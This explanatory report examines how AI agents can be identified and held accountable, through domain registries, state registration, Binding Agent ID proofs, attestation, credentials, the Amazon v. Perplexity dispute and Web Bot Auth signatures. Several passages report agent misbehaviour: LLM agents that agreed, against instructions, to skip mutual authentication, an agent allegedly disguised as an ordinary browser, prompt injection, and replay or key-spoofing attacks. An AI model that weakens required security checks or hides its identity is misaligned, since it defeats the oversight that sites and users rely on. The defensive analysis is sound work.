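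Domains also lapse. If the assistant company goes bankrupt and stops paying for assistant.example, a stranger can eventually register it and take control of its DNS records and web pages. The stranger can't produce the old owner's signatures, so a relying party that checks the log should notice. For the traveller, the log's more serious weakness is that the issuance entry identifies the owner by domain name and need not include a company name or address. Years later, the traveller could use the log to prove that the agent belonged to whoever held assistant.example in 2026, but would still need the registrar's old records to learn who that was.

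Even while a domain is active, its registrant may use a privacy service, which replaces the registrant's details in the public register with the service's own. Ihsanullah sees this as an advantage and calls it "pseudonymity with pierceability", meaning that an owner can stay hidden from casual observers but a registrar, a registry or a court can reveal who they are. The compromise makes sense for a serious crime, but it is of little use to a traveller who has lost $700 and would have to pay a lawyer to unmask a registrant in another country. Hiding owners also protects the privacy of ordinary people who run their own agents, which Binding Agent ID approaches differently.

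Even when the record names an owner, that owner may be a shell company with no money. Ihsanullah explicitly leaves the owner's trustworthiness to other sources, such as business registers and third-party credentials, and Courtney and colleagues leave audits and past conduct to separate rating services. This division of work is reasonable, since a directory need not also rate those it lists, but it means that the term "accountable entity" overstates what the record provides. Neither proposal requires an owner to carry insurance or set money aside for claims.

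There also has to be a way to resolve disputes with an agent's owner. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes the Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association has launched for this purpose. The protocol lets a company publish the terms of a sale, the governing law and the way to settle disputes in a form that agents can read before they commit. If the booking company used it, the traveller would at least know where to take her claim. This should work best between established businesses, because a fraudster could publish good terms and then ignore a ruling.

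### The commercial interest of registries and registrars

Companies that sell domain names stand to gain if every agent has one. Identity Digital runs or controls 271 top-level domains, according to a Wikipedia figure quoted in Agentic Web News' *Who owns that AI agent?* (2026). It also owns a registrar. The ANS draft's lead author works for GoDaddy, the largest registrar. The registry company Verisign has proposed its own system, described in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026). Another proposal, *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026), has a co-author from the registrar easyDNS.

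This interest may have affected the details. Ihsanullah allows an agent to have its own domain or a name under an existing one, but writes that DNSid's governance and privacy properties are strongest when each agent has its own domain. At $10 each, separate domains for the assistant company's 10,000 agents would cost $100,000 a year, while names under its existing domain would cost nothing extra. GoDaddy automates the domain test and the DNS set-up for ANS customers who bought their domains from it, but customers of other registrars must publish the records themselves.

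The proponents reply that they are opening up the system. Innovation Labs says it will not hold the registration data, and its interim chief executive, Allie Kline, argues that companies would reject a standard that gave such data to a large cloud provider. Under the ANS design, any organisation may run a registration authority or a log. GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on the project's steering committee. However, the committee must hold an election within a year, and after that no company may hold half or more of the seats.

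The strongest reply is that every country already uses DNS, companies already have names in it, and DNSid requires no change to the servers that run it. A new naming system would need years to spread, and its owners would have their own interests. These are good reasons to use domain names as identifiers, but they don't show that a registrant is a good substitute for a verified owner. Kline told Agentic Web News that DNS has always shown who is ultimately accountable for what appears online. The site corrected her, noting that DNS provides the names that accountability systems rely on but does not establish accountability by itself.

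### Registration by states

All these registers are voluntary. Ihsanullah acknowledges that a missing DNSid record proves nothing, since the agent's owner may have chosen not to publish one. A government can make registration compulsory, check applicants against its own records of people and companies, and punish false entries. Plans from three governments have attracted attention, and they differ in what they would register.

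China's plan is the most detailed. According to Biometric Update, which cites the South China Morning Post, the country has announced its first national standard for connections between AI agents. The standard has seven parts and includes a unified framework for managing the identities of all agents within what the plan calls a "closed-loop system". Companies could plug standardised components into this system. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, so a national standard does not by itself oblige anyone to register an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes the voluntary scheme for binding an agent's key to a verified person, which shows that China could also build up such a system without compulsion. With a single framework, a Chinese hotel would not have to judge an unknown registrar. The framework would also let the state see who runs which agents,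 and a foreign assistant might have no way to join.

Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents. Its residents already use state-issued digital identities to sign contracts and deal with public offices. If Estonia links each agent to a resident's identity, a relying party would have the name of a person whose identity the state had checked. This would be much better evidence of identity than a $10 domain. The relying party would still need a delegation chain to show whether that person had approved a particular purchase.

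Delaware's scheme, like the Chinese and Estonian ones, is still only a plan. The Next Web says it would give agents a legal identity, which could mean two very different things. If Delaware only gives each agent an official number linked to its owner, the result would resemble DNSid with a state clerk in place of a registrar. If it treats the agent as something like a company, able to make contracts and be sued in its own name, the traveller could bring her claim against the agent itself. That might leave her worse off, because a company's owners are usually not liable for its debts, and the assistant company could make its booking agent a separate legal entity with no money. She could then sue the agent but would have no way to recover her $700, unless Delaware also required agents to carry insurance or made their owners pay.

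## Binding Agent ID

The booking company can look up an agent's owner in a register and use a signature to confirm that an order came from whoever holds the agent's key. Neither check shows which program used the key. A thief who copies the key from the assistant company's server can run a different program, sign its orders, and pass every check. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes to close this gap by making the program itself part of the agent's identity.

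Lin and colleagues argue that, because an AI system has no legal standing of its own, the only workable way to assign responsibility is to treat each agent as a tool bound to a person or organisation. Their design should therefore let a stranger confirm that the right person is using the right program with the right settings.

### Tying an agent to a person and a program

Registration uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. It works as follows:

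1. An approved institution checks the traveller's identity and gives her a signed credential. Her software uses it to prove to the blockchain that she has passed the check, without revealing her name. The blockchain then creates a record for her.
2. Her device scans her face and reduces it to 128 numbers, called a template. The agent's configuration file stores the template along with the agent's rules.
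3. The software builds the agent's identifier from a hash-like commitment to the program, a hash of the configuration file, her user identifier and a readable name.
4. She signs the identifier and records it on the blockchain, which adds the agent to a public list of the agents bound to her.

When she gives the agent a task, it drafts a permission stating the task, scope and expiry date. Her device scans her face again, then signs the permission with her key. The scope could include the $1,200 limit.

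This scheme suits a person with her own agent better than it suits a business. One example in the paper is a sales agent that belongs to a retailer's sales division, and it is unclear whose face the device should scan when the owner is a division.

### What the zero-knowledge proofs establish

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Lin and colleagues use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs an ordinary program and produces a proof of the run. For a program P with registered commitment C, the proof establishes that

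P(public inputs, private inputs) = output  and  Commit(P) = C

Changing a single instruction changes the commitment, so a thief with the agent's key but a different program can't produce a valid proof.

The agent makes a series of these proofs. One compares a new face scan with the stored template, treating both as directions in space and requiring their similarity to reach a set threshold:

(new · stored) / (‖new‖ ‖stored‖) ≥ τ

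Another proof shows that the configuration file matches the hash on the blockchain. The agent then makes one proof for each turn of the task, in which it sends a prompt to a language model, receives a reply and calls a tool. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can skip a payment approval or replay an old step. A booking company only needs to check the last proof.

The proof does not cover the language model, which runs on another company's servers. The agent can show only that the model's reply came over an encrypted connection from, for example, OpenAI's address.

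Some of these guarantees look weaker than Lin and colleagues suggest. The face proof shows that two lists of numbers are similar, but not that a camera has just produced one of them. Someone who had stolen the configuration file could submit the stored template as the new scan and get a perfect match. The proof about web replies could also be faked. Both ends of an encrypted web connection share the key that protects the data, so whoever runs the agent could write a false reply and encrypt it just as the server would. Other systems avoid this by involving a third party in the connection, but the design as described doesn't include one. The owner's key is also still a weak point, because anyone who stole it could apparently register a hostile program as the agent's new version.

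### Measured costs

Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory.

| Stage | Running the program | Making the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
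| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The booking company does little of the work, but the agent needs nearly three minutes to prove a three-turn task. If this pattern continued, proving a 20-turn booking would take about 14 minutes and produce a 5.5 MB proof. According to the theoretical part of the paper, proof size stays constant at 150 to 250 KB however long the task, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 KB at every stage.

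Using the blockchain also costs money. The prototype used Ethereum's software, and Ethereum users pay for computation in units called gas, whose price varies. Registering a person took about 390,000 units and an agent about 508,000. Lin and colleagues consider the system practical where security matters more than speed. That seems reasonable for an agent booking an expensive holiday, but not for one that makes hundreds of small purchases a day.

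### Attestation by secure hardware

Hardware attestation addresses the same question as Binding Agent ID, which is what program is running. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot alter it. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. A relying party then compares the hash with the one it expects.

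Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip doesn't have to prove every instruction. In the prototype above, making a proof took roughly 2,000 times as long as running the program. At that ratio, proving a language model's ten-second reply would take more than five hours, so hardware attestation is the more realistic way to cover the model itself. But unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it requires the relying party to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or found a flaw in the chip.

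An attestation may not cover the model itself. The IETF draft on agent authentication uses SPIFFE, a system for naming running programs. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out that SPIFFE identifies the server or software container but not the model's weights. Their own design leaves out secure hardware so that it can run on more machines.

An auditor can also check a model without special hardware, by running recorded requests again and comparing the results. Suppose an operator secretly uses a cheaper model for a share ε of its requests, and a replay always exposes the swap. The operator passes *n* random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If that probability is at least α, then

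ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*)

After 100 clean checks, an auditor can be 95% confident that the operator swapped the model in no more than about 3% of requests. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives this bound and also tests how consistently real models reproduce their own outputs. Consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers, and with the least consistent models an auditor would struggle to tell a swap from ordinary variation.

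### Tools that the program acquires later

Zhou criticises Binding Agent ID for failing to detect when an agent gains new tools. An agent can discover tools through the Model Context Protocol while its program, and therefore its commitment, stays the same. A travel assistant that acquired a tool for transferring money would still pass every check. Attestation of the program alone would also miss the new tool.

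Zhou therefore puts a hash of the agent's full list of tools in its certificate, and a service grants access only if

H(tools now) = H(tools when certified)

Any new tool then requires fresh approval from a person or organisation. For open-source tools, the hash covers the code. For closed tools, it covers only the published description, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash. Checking a certificate takes about 0.097 milliseconds, or 13.8 milliseconds in a version that hides the list from the other side. Zhou also wants tamper-evident records of what agents exchange, because attestation leaves no record for an investigator to read.

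### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Binding Agent ID uses an existing standard for permissions, the verifiable credential, which is often paired with a decentralised identifier (DID). Both come from the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, and their designers had people in mind.

A decentralised identifier (DID) is one that its holder creates and controls, such as did:web:assistant.example:travel. It points to a short document that lists the holder's public keys and may include contact details. The document can be stored on a blockchain or an ordinary web server. A verifiable credential is a statement about a DID's holder in a standard format. The holder keeps it in a digital wallet, and a verifier checks it without contacting the issuer. For example, a travel association could issue a credential stating that the assistant belongs to a licensed agency,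 and the assistant could show it to any hotel.

The standards let different kinds of DID rely on different registries and rules, and they allow several credential formats. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) identifies this variation as a main obstacle to wide use. The paper's architecture adds a delegate to the usual roles of issuer, holder and verifier, and treats a blockchain as optional. Adaptations for agents are recent. Otsuka and colleagues report that the developers of MCP-I, which brings these credentials to the Model Context Protocol, donated it to an industry foundation in March 2026.

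In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) tested language models that handled credentials themselves. They built two domains with two agents each. In each domain, one agent had to obtain a credential from the other, and then agents from the two domains had to authenticate each other over A2A. Ordinary software did the cryptography, but OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, decided what to send and when. The researchers ran the steps within each domain 100 times per model and the step between domains 10 times.

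GPT-4.1 almost always succeeded across domains and within one of the two domains, but seldom within the other, although the instructions were nearly identical. Some agents forgot data they had already received, and others waited forever for a message. Models also misspelled or dropped parts of credentials while passing them on, which made the signatures invalid. These failures blocked honest agents but didn't let unauthorised ones in. A more serious failure occurred in one run, when an agent failed to authenticate and the two agents agreed, contrary to their instructions, that one-way authentication was enough.

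Even one security failure in more than 800 runs is a concern, because an attacker can keep trying and can argue for an exception. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on their set-up, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. They plan to move credential handling into ordinary code. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* recommends a similar separation, with a wallet that runs as its own process and gives the same response to every request it refuses, so an attacker can't learn from the refusals.

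Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also leave open who should count as a trusted issuer. The European Union keeps lists of approved issuers for people and companies, and they suggest adapting that system to agents.

### Intended behaviour and honest inputs

Even if all these checks work, the booking company doesn't know whether the order is what the traveller wanted. It knows that her registered program is running, with approved tools and a genuine reply from the model. A program commitment covers the instructions that send text to the model and act on the reply, but not how the model responds to a particular request. The model's provider could also change the model without altering the commitment.

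Proof of origin also does not make an input trustworthy. The agent can prove that a hotel review came from the real review site even if the review contains a prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no current credential scheme can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or the result of manipulation.

Credentials that describe the model help a little. In *AgentDID* (2026), the issuer checks which language model the agent uses and whether it can reach the tools it claims to have, then issues a credential. That credential describes the agent as it was on the day of the check. Ramil and colleagues warn that an operator could register a valid DID, build a good reputation and then secretly swap the model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a recorded profile. This would probably catch a replacement that behaves very differently, but it might miss one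 that misbehaves only when one hotel chain is involved.

### Copied, updated and changed agents

Two running copies of the traveller's assistant have the same program, configuration, owner and name, so they share one identifier in Binding Agent ID. As with any shared identifier, the booking company can't block one copy without blocking the other. This hardly matters if the company only needs someone to bill, because both copies can be traced to the same owner.

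Program updates cause the opposite problem. Fixing a harmless bug changes the program's commitment, so the agent can't produce valid proofs until its owner updates the record. Each record update uses about 129,000 units of gas, a quarter of what registration uses. If the assistant company has 10,000 customers with an agent each, one bug fix requires 10,000 record updates, and each customer has to authorise her own.

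An agent keeps the same identifier when it gains new memories. Zhou chose this deliberately, because an agent that needed a new certificate after every conversation would be useless. But after six months an assistant may prefer a certain hotel chain, either because it learned the preference or because a malicious page planted it, and its identifier will still be the same.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the identity is for. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. In the paper's hypothetical example, an assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home Internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because one of the agents routed traffic through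 a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route.

Binding Agent ID offers thin identity, which Arbel and colleagues think is not enough because owners often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do. They propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp's actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to guard the company's money and give control only to agents that share their goals, so that each company comes to act as one agent that responds to fines. This prediction assumes that the agents have stable, long-term aims. Hadfield and colleagues describe Delaware's plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" as a similar proposal, and both carry the risk that owners escape liability. Thin identity is enough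 for a disputed hotel bill, which only requires finding the traveller or the assistant company.

### What a stable identifier reveals

Flanagan's main concern is that services could use a lasting identifier to combine their data and identify an agent's user. Websites already track what people do, but an agent's requests may also reveal what someone is trying to achieve, the limits they face and which decisions they are willing to hand over. Her examples include people who use agents to look for affordable housing, get help with a disability or work out whether they can retire. A service could identify the software without identifying its user, but the details that agents exchange to establish trust may reveal who the user is.

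Binding Agent ID is vulnerable to this even though it keeps her name off the blockchain. Anyone can look up the list of agents bound to her record. If a hotel learns her name from a booking, it can connect that name to her other agents, perhaps including one listed as managing a medical condition. When she removes an agent, the system keeps that agent's history for auditors.

Designs that expose less prove something about a person without giving every service the same identifier. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* recommends the BBS signature scheme, which lets the holder show part of a credential and produces a fresh proof each time. Two services that compare these proofs can't tell that they came from the same credential. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) suggests that agents could use such proofs to show that their principals live in a certain country or qualify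 as investors.

These proofs can show that an accountable person exists, but nobody can hold that person to account unless someone keeps the link between the person and the proof.

### Who may lift the anonymity

Twenty-five researchers, regulators and industry representatives designed such an arrangement at a workshop in August 2026. Hadfield and colleagues describe it in the online magazine AI Frontiers. An independent registry checks who is behind an agent and issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which works like a car's number plate. "Pairwise" normally means that each service sees a different identifier, so a hotel and an airline can't use the identifiers to match their records.

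A service can ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile. A service that sells a map might ignore it, while a bank could require proof of authority and the principal's name. A neutral party holds sensitive data in escrow and releases it only through due process of law and only if the agent has caused harm.

This is a better compromise than a public list, but the protection is uneven. A hotel will usually ask for a guest's name anyway, so separate identifiers help more with searches and enquiries than with bookings. The suggested profile may also include the agent's intent, a short description of what it is trying to achieve. That would put the information Flanagan worries about in a central registry, where it would attract thieves and governments.

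The grounds for disclosure need more work. Hadfield and colleagues say that counterparties and third parties could trace an agent to its principal by asking the registry "as necessary", which is a much looser standard than due process. Due process itself varies by country. One court might order disclosure to help a cheated traveller, and another to find a journalist whose agent had collected embarrassing documents, on the grounds that the embarrassment was a harm. The workshop proposal does not settle which courts a registry must obey, or whether the registry must first warn the person so that she can object.

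Binding Agent ID is even less clear about how to identify an agent's owner. Lin and colleagues promise that every action will be traceable to the agent's owner, but they set out no procedure for getting the owner's name from the institution that checked the owner's identity. The institution may not even know which customer made a particular anonymous proof, unless the design gives it a way to find out.

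For small claims, a registry could forward the booking company's complaint to the principal without revealing the principal's name, and suspend the agent's identifier if nobody replied within a month. This would cost far less than a court order and protect honest principals' privacy. It would not recover $700 from a fraudster, who could abandon the identifier, but a registry that had actually checked the fraudster's identity could refuse to issue another.

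## Amazon v. Perplexity and signed web requests

Binding Agent ID and the registers help only when an agent presents an identity to the service it visits. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns a shopping agent that did not do this. Amazon wants such agents to announce themselves so that it can decide whether to admit them, while Perplexity holds that customers may shop with any software they like. The courts have not yet decided whether agents must disclose that they are agents. Meanwhile, engineers have developed a more reliable way for agents to identify themselves.

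### Amazon's complaint

Perplexity released its Comet web browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, but includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find running shoes on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. It works inside the user's Amazon account and can place orders there.

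Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this to Perplexity afterwards. In the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith places Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string at the core of the dispute. A browser sends this line of text to identify itself to a website, and an identifying string would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first tried to block the agent.

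Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The loss was the easiest of these to show, because Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

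Authorisation was a harder question because the customers had agreed to the Assistant's visits but Amazon had not. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco thought the question was close. On 9 March 2026 she decided that Amazon would probably win whether or not its customers had given permission, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts. It also required the company to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through them, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

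### Who visited the store

On appeal, Perplexity argued that it had never accessed Amazon's computers, so it needed no permission. Amazon's pages go to the customer's computer, and screenshots then go to Perplexity. The company compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without making Apple a visitor to the store. It added that the Assistant has no intent beyond what the user asks for.

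Amazon replied that Safari displays pages while the Assistant acts on them, and that Perplexity's servers direct each action. It relied on Facebook's suit against Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Power Ventures kept triggering messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the appeals court held it liable. Perplexity pointed to BrandTotal, whose browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to users. A district court declined to treat this copying as access.

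Smith found neither case a close match. The court in Power Ventures had assumed access without discussing it, and the Assistant does more than BrandTotal's passive copying. He turned to the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies but not tools such as the Assistant, so either the customer or Perplexity had to be the one accessing Amazon's computers. On 4 August 2026 the court concluded that the customer had accessed them with the Assistant's help, and it lifted the injunction.

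This is a sensible reading of a law against breaking into computers, but it makes a poor general rule for assigning responsibility. The court gave weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. If an assistant did the same shopping from its operator's data centre, the customer would notice no difference, but the operator's machines would contact Amazon and the operator might be unable to use this defence.

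The decision also draws attention to the customer, who has agreed to Amazon's terms of use. If she counts as the visitor and those terms forbid undeclared agents, Amazon could cancel her account. She may not know that she took this risk by letting an assistant buy her running shoes.

### The rulings so far

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | District court | Bars Perplexity's agents from Amazon customers' accounts |
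| March 2026 | Court of appeals | Suspends the ban during the appeal |
| 4 August 2026 | Court of appeals | Lifts the ban because Amazon is unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed its computers |
| 10 September 2026 | Court of appeals | Leaves the August decision in place |
| Reported 1 December 2026 | District court | Trims Amazon's amended suit but lets part of it proceed |

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The appeals court refused in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

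Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision depends on a particular account of which computers communicate with which.

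At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling lets Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), but it does not decide who is right.

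### Why the old signals prove little

If Perplexity had used an honest user-agent string, Amazon could have recognised the Assistant, but anyone who wanted to imitate the Assistant could have sent the same string. Visitors write their own user-agent strings, and nothing ties a string to a key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, points out that agents also have an innocent reason to describe themselves as Chrome, because many run on Chrome's underlying software and websites may not display properly for a browser they don't recognise.

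Network addresses often identify the wrong party. A cloud company owns the addresses of the machines it rents out, so an address may identify that company rather than the agent's operator. Addresses are even less useful to Amazon with Comet, because the requests come from the customer's own connection, as they would if she were clicking herself.

A third signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages. The file lists crawlers by name, and each crawler looks for its own name and may or may not comply. The file has no effect on a crawler that ignores it or gives another name.

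An agent could instead share a password with every site it visits, but it would need a separate arrangement with each site and would have to contact them all to change a stolen password.

### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Meunier and Major's protocol, known as Web Bot Auth, replaces these signals with a digital signature on each web request. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web message. For the Lisbon assistant, it would work like this:

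1. The assistant company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on its domain.
2. The agent adds three lines to its request to the hotel's website. They give the domain with the public key, list the signed parts, and contain the signature.
3. The website fetches the key file from that domain, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. It picks the key whose hash matches the identifier in the request, rebuilds the signed text from what it received, and checks the signature and expiry time.
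5. If everything matches, it can attribute the request to that key file's address and apply whatever policy it has for that address.

A simplified request to read a page about rooms might look like this:

```
GET /rooms/lisbon
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
    created=1798000000; expires=1798000300;
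    keyid="poqkLG..."; nonce="n9p433..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0Sq...:
```

The words in brackets list the parts of the request the signature covers. "@method" is GET, the instruction to read a page, "@authority" is the hotel's domain, and "@path" is the page requested. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are five minutes apart, which is how long the signature lasts. The tag marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature, which stops anyone from reusing a signature made for another purpose.

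The agent must sign the site's domain or the page's full address, the location of its own key, the signature's creation and expiry times, the key's identifier and the tag. It may leave out the method and path. The signature protects the contents of a form, such as a booking with a price in it, only if the agent adds a hash of the contents and signs that too. Meunier and Major made the hash optional because most automated requests only read pages.

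The website must record which address each key came from. An attacker could publish a key on his own domain, let the hotel's website store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming assistant.example as the source. A website that checked only for a matching key would wrongly attribute the request to the assistant company, which would have no way of noticing.

### Expiry times and nonces

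Someone who copies a signed request, perhaps from a log file, can send it again. If the signature covers only the compulsory parts and names the site's domain, the copier can also attach it to a different request. A signature made for a request to read about rooms would then also be valid on a request to order one. Signing the method and path prevents this, and the expiry time limits how long an exact copy works. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, which still gives an attacker a long time to resend a copy.

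A nonce, a one-time random value like the unique number in WIMSE's signed requests, can also stop exact copies. The website rejects any nonce it has seen before, and the thief can't replace the nonce without breaking the signature. The August 2026 version by Meunier and Major recommended nonces of 64 bytes. The September version leaves the details of nonces to the underlying standard, and each website's operator decides whether to require them.

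The website has to remember every nonce until its signature expires, so a short expiry time keeps the list small. At 100 requests a second, it would have to store 8.64 million nonces (about 553 megabytes) if signatures lasted 24 hours, but 30,000 (about 2 megabytes) if they lasted five minutes. A large site must also share the list among its servers, or a thief could send the same request to two of them at once.

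Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague feared the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection.

The protocol also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its file, but a website that has stored a copy of the file will keep accepting the key until that copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

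### What a valid signature leaves open

The signature shows only that whoever holds the key published at a particular address signed the request. Meunier and Major leave each site to judge the agent's operator, intentions and authority. If the traveller's assistant works through another company's remote browser, both can sign. The hotel then has evidence that the browser forwarded the assistant's request, but not that the company behind the assistant allowed the browser to act on the company's behalf.

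An agent can also switch to a new address or not sign its requests. The protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and Perplexity did not want Amazon to recognise the Assistant. A website can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but Meunier and Major warn that a site can't tell anything about the sender from a missing signature, because the sender could be a person using an ordinary browser. Amazon would still have to detect undeclared agents by other means.

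Signing is also awkward for a browser like Comet. If Perplexity put one secret key in every copy, someone could extract it. If it kept the key on its own servers, those servers would have to sign every request. A separate key for each customer would avoid both problems, but sites could use it to track that customer, and the draft advises against keys tied to individuals.

### Current use

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. It is on the path to becoming a standard but is not one yet, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a card on which an operator can state the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. One of its authors works for Amazon, so the company is involved in the technical work as well as the lawsuit.

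There is little evidence about the use of signed requests. According to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, AWS and the web-hosting company Vercel can check the signatures. Visa also uses signed requests to identify shopping agents.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical and safety features of 30 widely used, highly agentic products. It favours depth over breadth, so it is a better guide to the practices of leading developers than to those of agents in general. The number of products that sign their requests would also be a poor measure of how much traffic is signed. If only one of the 30 signed its requests, but it sent half of the group's traffic, half of the requests would be signed by 3% of the products.

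### Control and exclusion

Amazon argues that outside applications that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery services, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. In September 2026 it applied the same policy to Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it can use stored passwords without seeing them.

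Identification would help with some of these problems. A site that knows which operator sent a flood of requests can slow down that operator alone, and a bank can investigate an agent that tries many customers' accounts. Honest operators benefit too, because an impostor without their key can't damage their reputation.

Amazon launched its own shopping agents in 2025, and Perplexity claims the retailer wants to hold back competitors and keep showing customers advertisements, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Perplexity said an agent has no eyeballs for advertisements, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The appeals court gave some weight to customers' interests, saying a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to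 MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Outside groups also supported Perplexity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), and Smith quoted the brief's account of how Comet works. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

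Neither Amazon's comparison of Comet to a delivery service nor Perplexity's comparison of it to a browser quite fits. A delivery service sells restaurants' food through its own app, while Comet's user shops in an account she already has. Comet can also choose which product to buy, which a browser like Safari doesn't do.

A small developer can publish a key cheaply, and Web Bot Auth requires no agreement with a site in advance. But if large sites admit only the addresses they already know, they would turn away a new developer's agent even though its signature was valid. The draft's list of uses also includes showing different content to agents, which could mean a simpler page or a higher price.

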